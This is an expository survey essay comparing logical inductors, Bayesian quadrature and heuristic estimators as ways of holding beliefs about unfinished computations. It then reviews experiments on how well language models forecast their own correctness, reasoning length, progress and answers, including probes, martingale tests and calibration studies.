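A logical inductor can assign a probability to any claim its language can express. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must deal with an unfamiliar program and wants a probability that the program will cooperate before there is a proof either way. Bayesian quadrature gives a probability distribution only over one function and its integral. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) treats numerical error as only one source of error in a simulation, so a narrow posterior for the solution of an equation is no evidence that the equation describes the real system correctly.

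The narrow range makes it easier to revise beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayes' theorem requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to every possible observation. The Wiener prior does this. Before any evaluation, it treats f(1/2) as normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2, which determines how a program should update if it finds that f(1/2) = 0.25. Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, implies no probability that a particular theorem will enter the database tomorrow. A logical inductor avoids this requirement by letting traders compete, but its revisions are hard to follow. A user of Bayesian quadrature can trace a change in the estimate to a particular function value, whereas an inductor's prices come from a search that balances the orders of many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this mechanism is "not very transparent".

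The user of a numerical method can also examine its prior. Hennig and colleagues point out that numerical methods have an advantage over most of statistics because the computer has the source code of the function it is integrating. While running, it can test how many times the function is differentiable. For x², this test would show that the Wiener prior fits poorly. A logical inductor has no explicit prior over sentences to examine, and its early prices depend on an arbitrary ordering of traders.

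### What a belief costs

The trapezoid rule's error bar takes almost no computation, since its variance is 1/(12N²) for any function. With other Gaussian process priors, the program may have to solve a system of N equations to combine N evaluations. That overhead is hard to justify when each evaluation takes nanoseconds, and Hennig and colleagues leave open how small it can become.

The overhead is more worthwhile when each evaluation takes a lot of computation or the problem has many dimensions. Hennig and colleagues tested a quadrature method on simulated observations of a star with two planets, where scoring the two-planet model required an integral over 19 parameters. The method used its posterior to choose where to evaluate the function next. It reached a given precision in much less running time than random sampling, even with the overhead included.

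Forming a logical inductor's belief about a computation can easily take more computing than the computation itself. The theorems about timely learning measure time in days, which are rounds of the algorithm, and don't limit the work done within a day. Garrabrant and colleagues made the same point about inductive coherence, where the time to calculate a single probability "may be exponential or worse". An inductor that is far ahead of its deductive process may therefore have done more computing than running the program would take.

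### Beliefs about later beliefs

A logical inductor can assign a probability to a sentence that mentions that very probability. Bayesian quadrature cannot express such a sentence, but it can forecast how its own estimate and uncertainty will change. Suppose the program has integrated x² with two intervals, which gives an estimate of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.144, and is about to use four. It can calculate that the standard deviation will fall to 0.072, and that its forecast for the new estimate has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The new estimate is actually 0.344, well within the expected range. These forecasts follow exactly from the prior and are only as good as the prior is.

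### One claim put to both

The claim that the integral of x² from 0 to 1 exceeds 0.35 is false, because the integral is 1/3. With two intervals, the quadrature posterior gives the claim a probability of about 57%, since 0.35 is 0.17 standard deviations below the estimate. The probability falls to 47% with four intervals, 30% with ten, 13% with twenty and 0.2% with fifty.

The 57% figure is justified even after only two intervals, because if one drew many Wiener paths, applied the method to each and collected the claims to which it gave 57%, about 57% of them would be true. This guarantee holds at every N, but only on average over paths drawn from the prior.

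A logical inductor must eventually price the same claim near 0, though its price on any particular day could be anything. The stronger theorems need a sequence, such as

φₙ = "the integral of x² + nx from 0 to 1 exceeds 0.35 + n/2".

The true value is 1/3 + n/2, so every φₙ is false. The trapezoid rule is exact on the linear term nx, so with two intervals the quadrature method assigns the same 57% probability to all of these false claims. Provability induction applies to their negations, so the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ on day n tends to 0.

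Now suppose 57% of the claims are true, but the functions are so irregular that no efficient method can tell which ones. The inductor's prices would then tend to 57 cents. It would have learned this number from earlier cases, whereas the quadrature method derives its number from an assumption about the function.

The inductor's guarantee takes effect only after some unknown day, and the quadrature guarantee does not cover a single chosen function, so neither certifies the forecast for x² after two intervals.

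### Estimates that respond to arguments

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity without a proof or a record of similar cases. For example, let N be one billion, and consider how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N. About one in N whole numbers of this size is prime, so a reasonable estimate is 1,000. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give this example and add that one can be quite confident that the number is between 500 and 2,000, although a proof may require an infeasible search.

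A heuristic estimator, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set Π of formal arguments and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). It does not search for arguments itself, just as a proof checker does not search for proofs. If no argument connects two parts of an expression, it treats them as independent by default. It is meant to handle mathematics in general, like a logical inductor, and it returns a number that it adjusts as partial calculations arrive, like a quadrature method.

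In their main example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimals of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Also proving that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it equals the true sum, 78. An argument that only narrowed a digit down to 5, 6, 7 or 8 would raise the estimate for that digit from 4.5 to 6.5.

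A logical inductor would get its initial estimate of 4.5 from experience, by giving more influence to methods that had predicted such digits well. Christiano and colleagues call this inductive reasoning. They want an estimator that instead reasons deductively, from the structure of the expression and the arguments it has received.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper starts from the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and turns it into two conditions. The condition of iterated estimation is that, whenever Π′ is a subset of Π,

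G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator that has seen only π₁₀₁ should therefore expect its estimate to remain 90.5 after it sees the second proof. The estimate in fact drops to 90, but the estimator had no reason to expect a drop rather than a rise. This is the martingale property applied to arguments instead of observations.

Error orthogonality extends the idea to other quantities. For any expressions X and Y, and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

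G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition requires that an estimate of X not help predict this error. If it did, one could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X.

Let X be the sixth decimal of √101. Suppose the estimates of X and Y will both use π₁₀₁, but the estimator has not yet been given this proof. Whatever the digit is, the estimate of Y will already take it into account, so the expected product is 0. The result changes if Π leaves out an argument that the estimator has already been given. If Π and Π₁ are empty but the estimator now has π₁₀₁, it estimates that the old value of 90 is 0.5 too low, and the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The expected product is also positive if the estimate of X will use π₁₀₁ and the estimate of Y will ignore it, because the estimate of Y is then too low when the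 digit is high. With ten equally likely digits, the expected product is 8.25, the variance of one digit.

Both conditions are modeled on laws of ordinary conditional expectation, so a Bayesian quadrature method with a fixed prior automatically satisfies them under that prior, even while it overestimates the integral of x² at every stage. The conditions concern what the estimator can predict, so satisfying them does not make it accurate.

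Christiano and colleagues find that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation without otherwise reasoning well, by recognising any expression of the form G(Y | Π) and replacing it with its current estimate of Y. They also find the conditions hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case requires G to estimate the output of its own code.

### Averaging over a distribution instead

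They then try a condition that does not refer to G's estimates of itself. Given a distribution of expressions, an estimator is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the average of (Y − G(Y | Π)) × X over that distribution is zero. Taking X = 1 requires the errors to average zero. For example, if Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent normal variables with mean 0, the estimate 3b has the right average, and its error, 2a, is unrelated to the estimate. But the estimate isn't accurate with respect to a, and adding 2a would correct it.

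This condition resembles the calibration test of drawing problems from a prior, and Christiano and colleagues found it too demanding in simple cases. One case is the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. This equals a sum with one term for each way of sorting the variables into pairs, which is more than 650 million terms for 20 variables. An argument might consist of a fast calculation of part of the sum. Combining two such partial sums by linear regression requires the number of terms they share, and Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating this number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture that no other fast method of combining the partial sums would be exactly accurate either. Random sampling gives an approximate answer, but it can take extremely long when the partial sums are nearly identical.

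The other case is the permanent of a matrix, the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. Simple estimates use the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole matrix. A regression can combine all three accurately, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate avoids these negative estimates, but the result is not accurate in the required sense.

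Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot replace the original conditions, partly because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary, and they have not found a formal version of the principle that satisfies them. They also leave open how to handle selective arguments. In the square-root example, someone who supplied only the proofs for √101 and √104, whose digits are 5 and 9, would raise the estimate to 95 even though the true sum is 78.

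### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, the research group behind most of this work, adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes looking for estimators that predict a neural network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an estimator exists for every type of network. Given an explanation roughly no longer than the network's parameters, the estimator should take no more time than k runs of the network and have a squared error no larger than that of the average from k random runs.

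An explanation could meet a naive version of this goal by stating the answer, much as an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by fiat. The final version averages the error over randomly chosen contexts, so a short explanation cannot list all the answers.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it cannot assume unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a function takes 20-bit inputs, a structural argument suggests that its average is 0, and the function returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it received an argument that explained the pattern. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center still has no clear definition of the term.

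The strongest results concern random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also from the Alignment Research Center, describes methods that roughly match or beat sampling at counting the solutions of random logical formulas and at measuring the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. The methods fall further behind sampling when estimating permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

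In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. Their estimator starts from the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes its means, covariances and higher-order statistics. They prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the estimator is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

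The estimator's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. With the same computing budget as 5,695 random runs, its relative error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, which sampling would almost always miss.

These results reduce the computation needed to form a belief, but they do not supply the missing account of unpredictable errors. The theorem limits the squared error averaged over random weights, and the method gives no error bar for its estimate on a particular network. The method also has good guarantees only for untrained networks. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center has since set up a public contest to improve the estimators, with a total prize pool of at least $100,000, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box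 Estimation Challenge*. Its partner AIcrowd describes estimation for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### What carries over to a language model

A language model's prior is implicit in its internal numbers, and nobody has written it down. Researchers therefore can't use the simulation test for numerical methods without modification, because it starts by drawing true answers from the prior. They have to use a set of test questions instead, and the objection that the distribution is arbitrary then applies to their choice of questions. The theorems about logical inductors don't apply to language models either, because a language model doesn't run a market in which every efficient bettor can correct the prices.

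A language model also chooses each step of its reasoning based on earlier ones, but its confidence can still be reliable. Hennig and colleagues' general recipe for numerical methods includes a rule for choosing the next calculation from the results so far, and such a rule is harmless if the method updates on everything that influenced the choice. BayesCG fails because its directions depend on the unknown solution and its update formula does not account for this. A language model could make a similar mistake if it rechecked an answer until one check agreed and then based its confidence on that check alone.

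For a reasoning model, iterated estimation corresponds to the comparison, described earlier, of its confidence before and after reasoning. The accuracy condition adds a test that can be run once the answers are known. Let p be the stated confidence, c the outcome (1 or 0), and X any quantity the model could have known when it stated p. The average of (c − p) × X should be zero.

In the earlier example of twenty questions, a constant confidence of 0.65 passes this test for X = 1 and for X = p. Now let X be 1 for the ten questions on which the model originally stated 0.9, and 0 for the rest. The model got seven of those ten right, so the average is (7 − 6.5)/20 = 0.025, and the constant forecast fails. Stating 0.7 on those ten questions and 0.6 on the others passes the test for all three choices of X. Expected calibration error is zero for both sets of reports, so it does not distinguish them.

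## Experiments on forecasts made before and during reasoning

Researchers can measure what a language model expects of its own reasoning by asking it for a probability, having a second model judge how confident the text is, or training a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates a quantity, such as the chance of a correct answer, from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, its success shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but not that the model uses this information or could report it.

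### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each question and before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. A new question's score is

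score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|,

where h is the list of activations, w is the difference between the averages and μ is their midpoint. A high score means that the activations resemble those that preceded correct answers.

The models always chose the most likely continuation, so each answer was determined once the model had the question. Any uncertainty about what the model would write was therefore logical rather than due to chance.

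The researchers trained the probe on general trivia and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's own stated confidence and with classifiers that used only the text of the question. On new trivia questions, one of the text classifiers did slightly better than the probe. On other subjects, the probe usually did better. Its AUROC exceeded that of the best alternative by 0.05 to 0.18 for naming the country a city is in, by 0.10 to 0.22 for birth years, by 0.04 to 0.15 for Olympic medals and by 0.28 to 0.39 for simple sums such as 5 plus 2. The text classifiers had probably learned which trivia topics were hard, and this helps little with questions about birth years.

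No method did much better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. Of all the test sets, GSM8K comes closest to testing forecasts about unfinished computations, because success on a word problem depends on steps the model has yet to take. A model that has read a trivia question may already have retrieved the answer internally. However, the result shows only that a probe trained on trivia doesn't transfer to word problems, and a probe trained on word problems might do better. The scores also aren't probabilities, so the experiment tested whether the probe ranks questions correctly, not whether it is calibrated.

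### Predicting success from the first words of a solution

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on models that had already begun to reason about competition mathematics. The sample had 750 easy and 750 hard problems, classified by the dataset's difficulty levels. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. After four tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that used the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

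Four tokens are too few to contain any of the solution, so most of this information must come from the question. Much of it could be whether the problem is easy or hard. At Qwen3-8B's success rates, about 638 of the 879 correct answers would be to easy problems, and about 509 of the 621 wrong ones to hard problems. Given pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, a forecaster who knew only the difficulty label would rank the correct one higher in 60% of pairs and tie in 36%, which gives an AUROC of 0.77.

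David controlled for this by scoring the two groups separately. After four tokens the AUROC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, and after 32 tokens it was 0.84 and 0.76. The probe therefore detects something besides the group label, although problems within a group also differ in difficulty.

The probe's overall score declines later in the reasoning. David attributes this to selection, because the easy problems finish early and leave mostly hard ones in the sample. The 512-token limit on each response also complicates the result, since 566 of the 1,500 responses reached it. If most of those counted as wrong because the model had not finished, the probe was partly predicting which solutions would be long.

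A stricter control for difficulty compares two attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to forecasts that already accounted for difficulty. They still helped distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

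Models also differ in when the information appears. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from activations at the first reasoning step, 98% of the score from the full trace. For DS-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, the first-step score was 0.686. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average probe scores of successful and unsuccessful traces were furthest apart at the first step, with a gap of 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 during reasoning. The pattern in Qwen2.5-3B is what one would expect if the probe relied mainly on the question, while the growing gap in Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the probe also detects mistakes as they accumulate.

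These experiments label each partial trace with the outcome of a single run, although the same beginning can succeed in one run and fail in another. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) therefore also trains probes on rollout rates. A rollout rate is the share of correct answers when the model continues the same partial trace many times. It estimates the model's probability of reaching the correct answer from that point, so it is a better target for a calibrated forecast than a single outcome.

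### How long the reasoning will take

A model's activations also contain information about how much reasoning remains. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observed in *Fuel Gauge* that models reason for longer on benchmarks where they are less accurate, and inferred that the length of a reasoning trace should be predictable from the question alone. Their predictor, however, takes readings throughout the reasoning. A network with 82,000 parameters uses the activations for the most recent eight tokens to estimate what fraction of the reasoning remains. This "fuel level" should fall from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A program then fits a straight line to the readings so far and extends it to zero to predict the total length. For example, if the readings have fallen steadily to 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, it predicts a total of 5,000.

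Yang and colleagues trained the gauge on 200 traces from a general knowledge test and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They divided the total error in predicted length by the total actual length, counting a prediction at every token.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the average length | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Same network, predicting the length directly | 0.49 | 0.58 |
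| Fuel Gauge | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The figures include predictions made near the end of the reasoning, so they don't show how accurate a forecast made from the question alone would be. The gauge seems to detect something that influences when the model stops. When the researchers changed the activations to raise or lower the gauge's reading, the reasoning became longer or shorter almost in proportion.

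An observer without access to the activations can also estimate reasoning length. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a system to help customers check their bills from companies that charge for hidden reasoning. It estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the finished answer, and in one test it came within a third of the true number 63.81% of the time. Because it needs the finished answer, it does not forecast length, but the result suggests that the visible text contains much of the information about length.

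### Reports of progress

In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) define progress as the number of tokens written so far divided by the number in the completed trace. They first trained probes to predict which of ten equal stages a mathematical trace had reached at each point. The best probe for Qwen3-4B predicted the right stage 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 21.2% on traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which were longer than any in its training data.

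They then fine-tuned three small models to write a percentage at intervals during their reasoning. The models could have learned to extrapolate from their own earlier reports, which came at fairly regular intervals in the training data. To discourage this, the researchers hid randomly selected reports in some training runs. Qwen3-4B trained this way gave the best results, with a mean absolute error of 0.161 (about 16 percentage points) on mathematics problems, compared with 0.231 when it was trained with no reports hidden.

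Always reporting 50% would give an error of 0.25 if the reports were spread evenly along the trace. The best versions of the two smaller models, Qwen3-0.6B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, had errors of 0.280 and 0.294, so always reporting 50% would probably have been more accurate.

A stronger baseline divides the current position by the average length of traces on the same set of problems. On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, this formula had an error of 18.8 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, compared with 14.4 for the best trained version. On logic and spatial puzzles, the trained model's error was 0.157, but simple length formulas often did as well or better. Much of the model's apparent ability to track its progress could therefore come from having learned how long solutions usually are.

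Trained models were also not always more accurate than probes. On the 40 longest traces, the best trained version of Qwen3-4B had an error of 19.4 percentage points, while the best probe on the original model had an error of 13.7. So a model's activations can contain better information about its progress than the model's reports do after training.

### How much of the error is due to chance

Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because a model draws its tokens at random and the same partial trace can lead to solutions of different lengths. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this by taking six partial traces from each of 500 solutions and letting the model continue each one eight times, for a total of 24,000 continuations per model. Each continuation implies a value for the progress at the point where it began:

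g = k / (k + r),

where k is the number of tokens already written and r is the number in the continuation. Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens, and half of its continuations take another 600 tokens while half take another 1,000. Progress at that point is then 0.625 or 0.5, depending on the continuation. The average is 0.5625, and each value differs from it by 0.0625.

The average difference over all partial traces measures how ambiguous progress is. It was 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.059 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 0.027 for Qwen3-4B. A forecaster who knew the full range of possible continuations, but not which one would occur, would have an average error of about this size.

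The best trained version of Qwen3-4B had an error six times as large as that model's ambiguity. The two numbers are not exactly comparable, because the ambiguity comes from the original model and a narrower set of problems, but chance clearly explains only a small part of the error. The rest is mostly logical uncertainty, because the text so far and the model's internal numbers already determine how likely each length is.

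### Whether revisions are predictable

A forecast should also change in the right way as reasoning continues, so that nobody can predict the direction of a revision from the current belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this martingale property with a regression. They take a belief b before some reasoning and the change Δb after it, for many questions, and fit the line

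Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. If the martingale property holds, the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises on average by 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2.

The researchers tested six models on three kinds of questions. The first came from forecasting sites and asked whether an event would happen. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The third asked whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged the belief expressed after each step of the reasoning. The scores below are changes per step for models given no special instruction about how to reason.

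| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All the scores except GPT-4o's in forecasting differ significantly from zero. In two other conditions, He and colleagues told the models to question their first opinion or to defend it. Across all three conditions, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and the averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. After adjusting for the type of question and other conditions, DeepSeek R1 had a significantly lower slope than the other models, which differed little from one another. Telling the models to question their first opinion made no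 significant difference.

When two copies of a model instead debated a question, none of the slopes for forecasting differed significantly from zero. Several of the slopes for paper acceptance did, the largest being 0.252.

### What the slopes mean

He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as "belief entrenchment", a tendency to revise beliefs in favour of one's existing opinion. Before accepting this, one has to consider errors in the judge's readings. Random errors in the first reading cannot produce a positive slope. If the judge reads the first belief as too high, the change that follows looks too low. For a reasoner who satisfies the martingale property, the measured slope would be

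−Var(e) / (Var(b) + Var(e)),

where e is the reading error. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and errors one of 0.1, the slope is −0.1. Random error therefore hides entrenchment instead of creating it.

Hindsight could have the opposite effect. The judge received all the steps at once and filled in a belief for each, with an instruction to consider only the steps up to that point. Suppose that knowing the next belief shifts the judge's reading of the current one a fraction a of the way towards it. For the same rational reasoner, the measured slope would be

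a(1 − a)Var(Δb) / (Var(b) + a²Var(Δb)).

With a = 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.3 for beliefs and 0.1 for changes, this is about 0.02. Hindsight of this size would explain about half of the average slope for forecasting and a fifth of the slope for ChangeMyView. Two human evaluators' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, but the evaluators did the task the same way as the judge and could have made the same mistake.

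A positive slope, even when measured accurately, does not necessarily mean that the reasoning was bad. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to claims of which 80% are true and 0.4 to claims of which 20% are true, and then works out every answer correctly. Its average belief rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second, so the slope is 2. The only fault was that the first forecasts were too cautious. Overconfidence after reasoning can also produce a positive slope, so the slope alone does not show which of the two occurred.

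For forecasting questions, the evidence on accuracy favours He and colleagues' interpretation, because conditions with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On their fitted line, a slope of zero corresponds to a score slightly better than this, and a slope of 0.04 to one slightly worse. They did not establish the same relationship for paper acceptance, and ChangeMyView has no correct answers to check.

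The slope also misses some violations of the martingale property. If every belief rises by 0.1, the revisions are entirely predictable, but β₁ is zero because the rise does not depend on the initial belief. This drift would appear in the constant β₀.

These experiments are relevant to unfinished computations because the models received no new information while they reasoned, so every change in their forecasts came from reasoning. But most of the questions are about the world, and reasoning alone cannot settle whether a future event will happen. It is still unknown whether the slopes would be similar for problems that a model can solve by calculation alone.

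### Making beliefs more stable

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions so that they could calculate the probability of each option directly from the model's outputs, without a judge. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly within a single response. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off, although they should have stayed the same on average, because repetition provides no new information about the question.

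The drift decreased when the researchers sampled a few answers separately and added them to the prompt before the model began. It also decreased when they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched the ones it would give after more answers.

The effects on calibration were mixed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, asking the model once gave 78% accuracy and an ECE of 0.107. Asking it repeatedly with five separately sampled answers in the prompt gave the same accuracy but a worse ECE of 0.197. The fine-tuned model with five sampled answers had 77% accuracy and an ECE of 0.067. On a set of science questions, the fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.194 with one sampled answer and 0.085 with five, compared with 0.125 when the original model was asked once.

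Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational belief but does not guarantee calibration. In their main experiments, models did not reason between answers, so the experiments tested whether a model's beliefs are stable when it repeats itself. This is an easier requirement than revising beliefs correctly during a calculation.

### Longer reasoning and calibration

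More reasoning usually makes answers more accurate, but it can raise confidence too. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini for answers and confidence at low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort. The effect varied by benchmark. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, which requires the model to work out the intermediate steps itself, both measures barely changed. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose much more.

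A likely reason for the difference is that reasoning can solve a science problem but rarely supplies a fact the model doesn't have. On SimpleQA, the extra text could make an answer seem better supported without making it more likely to be right.

The improvement on GPQA may reflect higher accuracy rather than better estimates by the models of their own chances. Reasoning models mostly stated confidence between 85% and 100%. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its ECE falls from 0.3 to 0.2 when its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, even though its forecasts are no more informative. Mei and colleagues tested four models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on five benchmarks and found that each model had lower ECE on the benchmarks where it was more accurate, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude to almost exactly −1 for Gemini.

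They also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This is undesirable for anyone relying on those answers, but it is weaker evidence of miscalibration than the result on SimpleQA, because even a well-calibrated model would become more confident as effort made it more accurate, including on some questions that it still got wrong.

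Asking a model to review finished reasoning had mixed effects too. In a second experiment, a fresh copy of each model received the reasoning trace and rated its confidence in the original answer. Instructions to look for flaws improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident after the review.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that longer reasoning can cause overconfidence. In their theoretical model, the reasoner commits to a first guess and then produces text that supports it, so its confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions under four different instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work.

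| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath base their conclusion on the last column, where calibration is worst with light reasoning. But those numbers cannot be right if they describe the same responses as the other columns. Gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out in the ECE, so the ECE must be at least as large as the overall gap. With no reasoning, the overall gap is 0.493, but the reported ECE is 0.044.

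The overall gap between confidence and accuracy, by contrast, is about half as large with heavy reasoning as with none. Average confidence, calculated by adding the gap to accuracy, rose only from 0.954 to 0.984, while accuracy rose by 28 percentage points. The rise in accuracy contradicts the assumption that the chance of being right stays fixed after the first guess. The comparison is uncertain because only 42% of the study's responses contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence. Models may be more likely to leave out their confidence when they are unsure, and the share of missing responses may have differed between instructions.

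On this measure, the trick questions resemble GPQA. Reasoning raised accuracy much more than confidence, so the model became less overconfident overall, even though it still stated more than 95% confidence.

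## Experiments on models predicting their own behaviour

Researchers have also asked models to predict their own answers or choices without letting them answer first. A correct prediction does not always show that a model has special knowledge of itself, since anyone familiar with chatbots could predict that one would refuse to help build a bomb. Many of the experiments therefore look for privileged access, which is knowledge of a system's own states that an outside observer with the same external evidence lacks.

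### Three routes to a self-prediction

Suppose a developer asks a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, use this example. The model could reach a prediction in three ways:

- **Silent run.** It continues the phrase internally, gets "Fuji", and reads off the "u".
- **Stored result.** Earlier processing has left a state in its activations that already fixes the answer, and it reports that state.
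- **Generalisation.** It relies on what language models usually write in such cases, which an outsider could do equally well.

A model passes its text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. If it isn't allowed to write out any reasoning, it has to work out its answer and then examine it within those layers. This may be possible for a one-word answer but not for a long proof.

Different experiments separate different routes.

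| Experiment | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it | Generalisation from the other two routes |
| Change the model's behaviour, then ask again | Remembered facts about old behaviour from access to current behaviour |
| Alter the model's activations | Reading a stored result from working it out again |
| Ask about longer answers | A silent run from routes that do not depend on the answer's length |

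### Training models on questions about themselves

Binder and colleagues first recorded a model's most likely answer to a prompt. In a separate conversation, they told the model to suppose it had received this prompt and asked about a property of its answer, such as its second character or whether it was an even number. Because they asked about a property, the model could not succeed by simply answering the prompt.

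They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions and tested them on six datasets not used in training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first model's behaviour. If both models were only generalising from the examples, neither should have had a consistent advantage.

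| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

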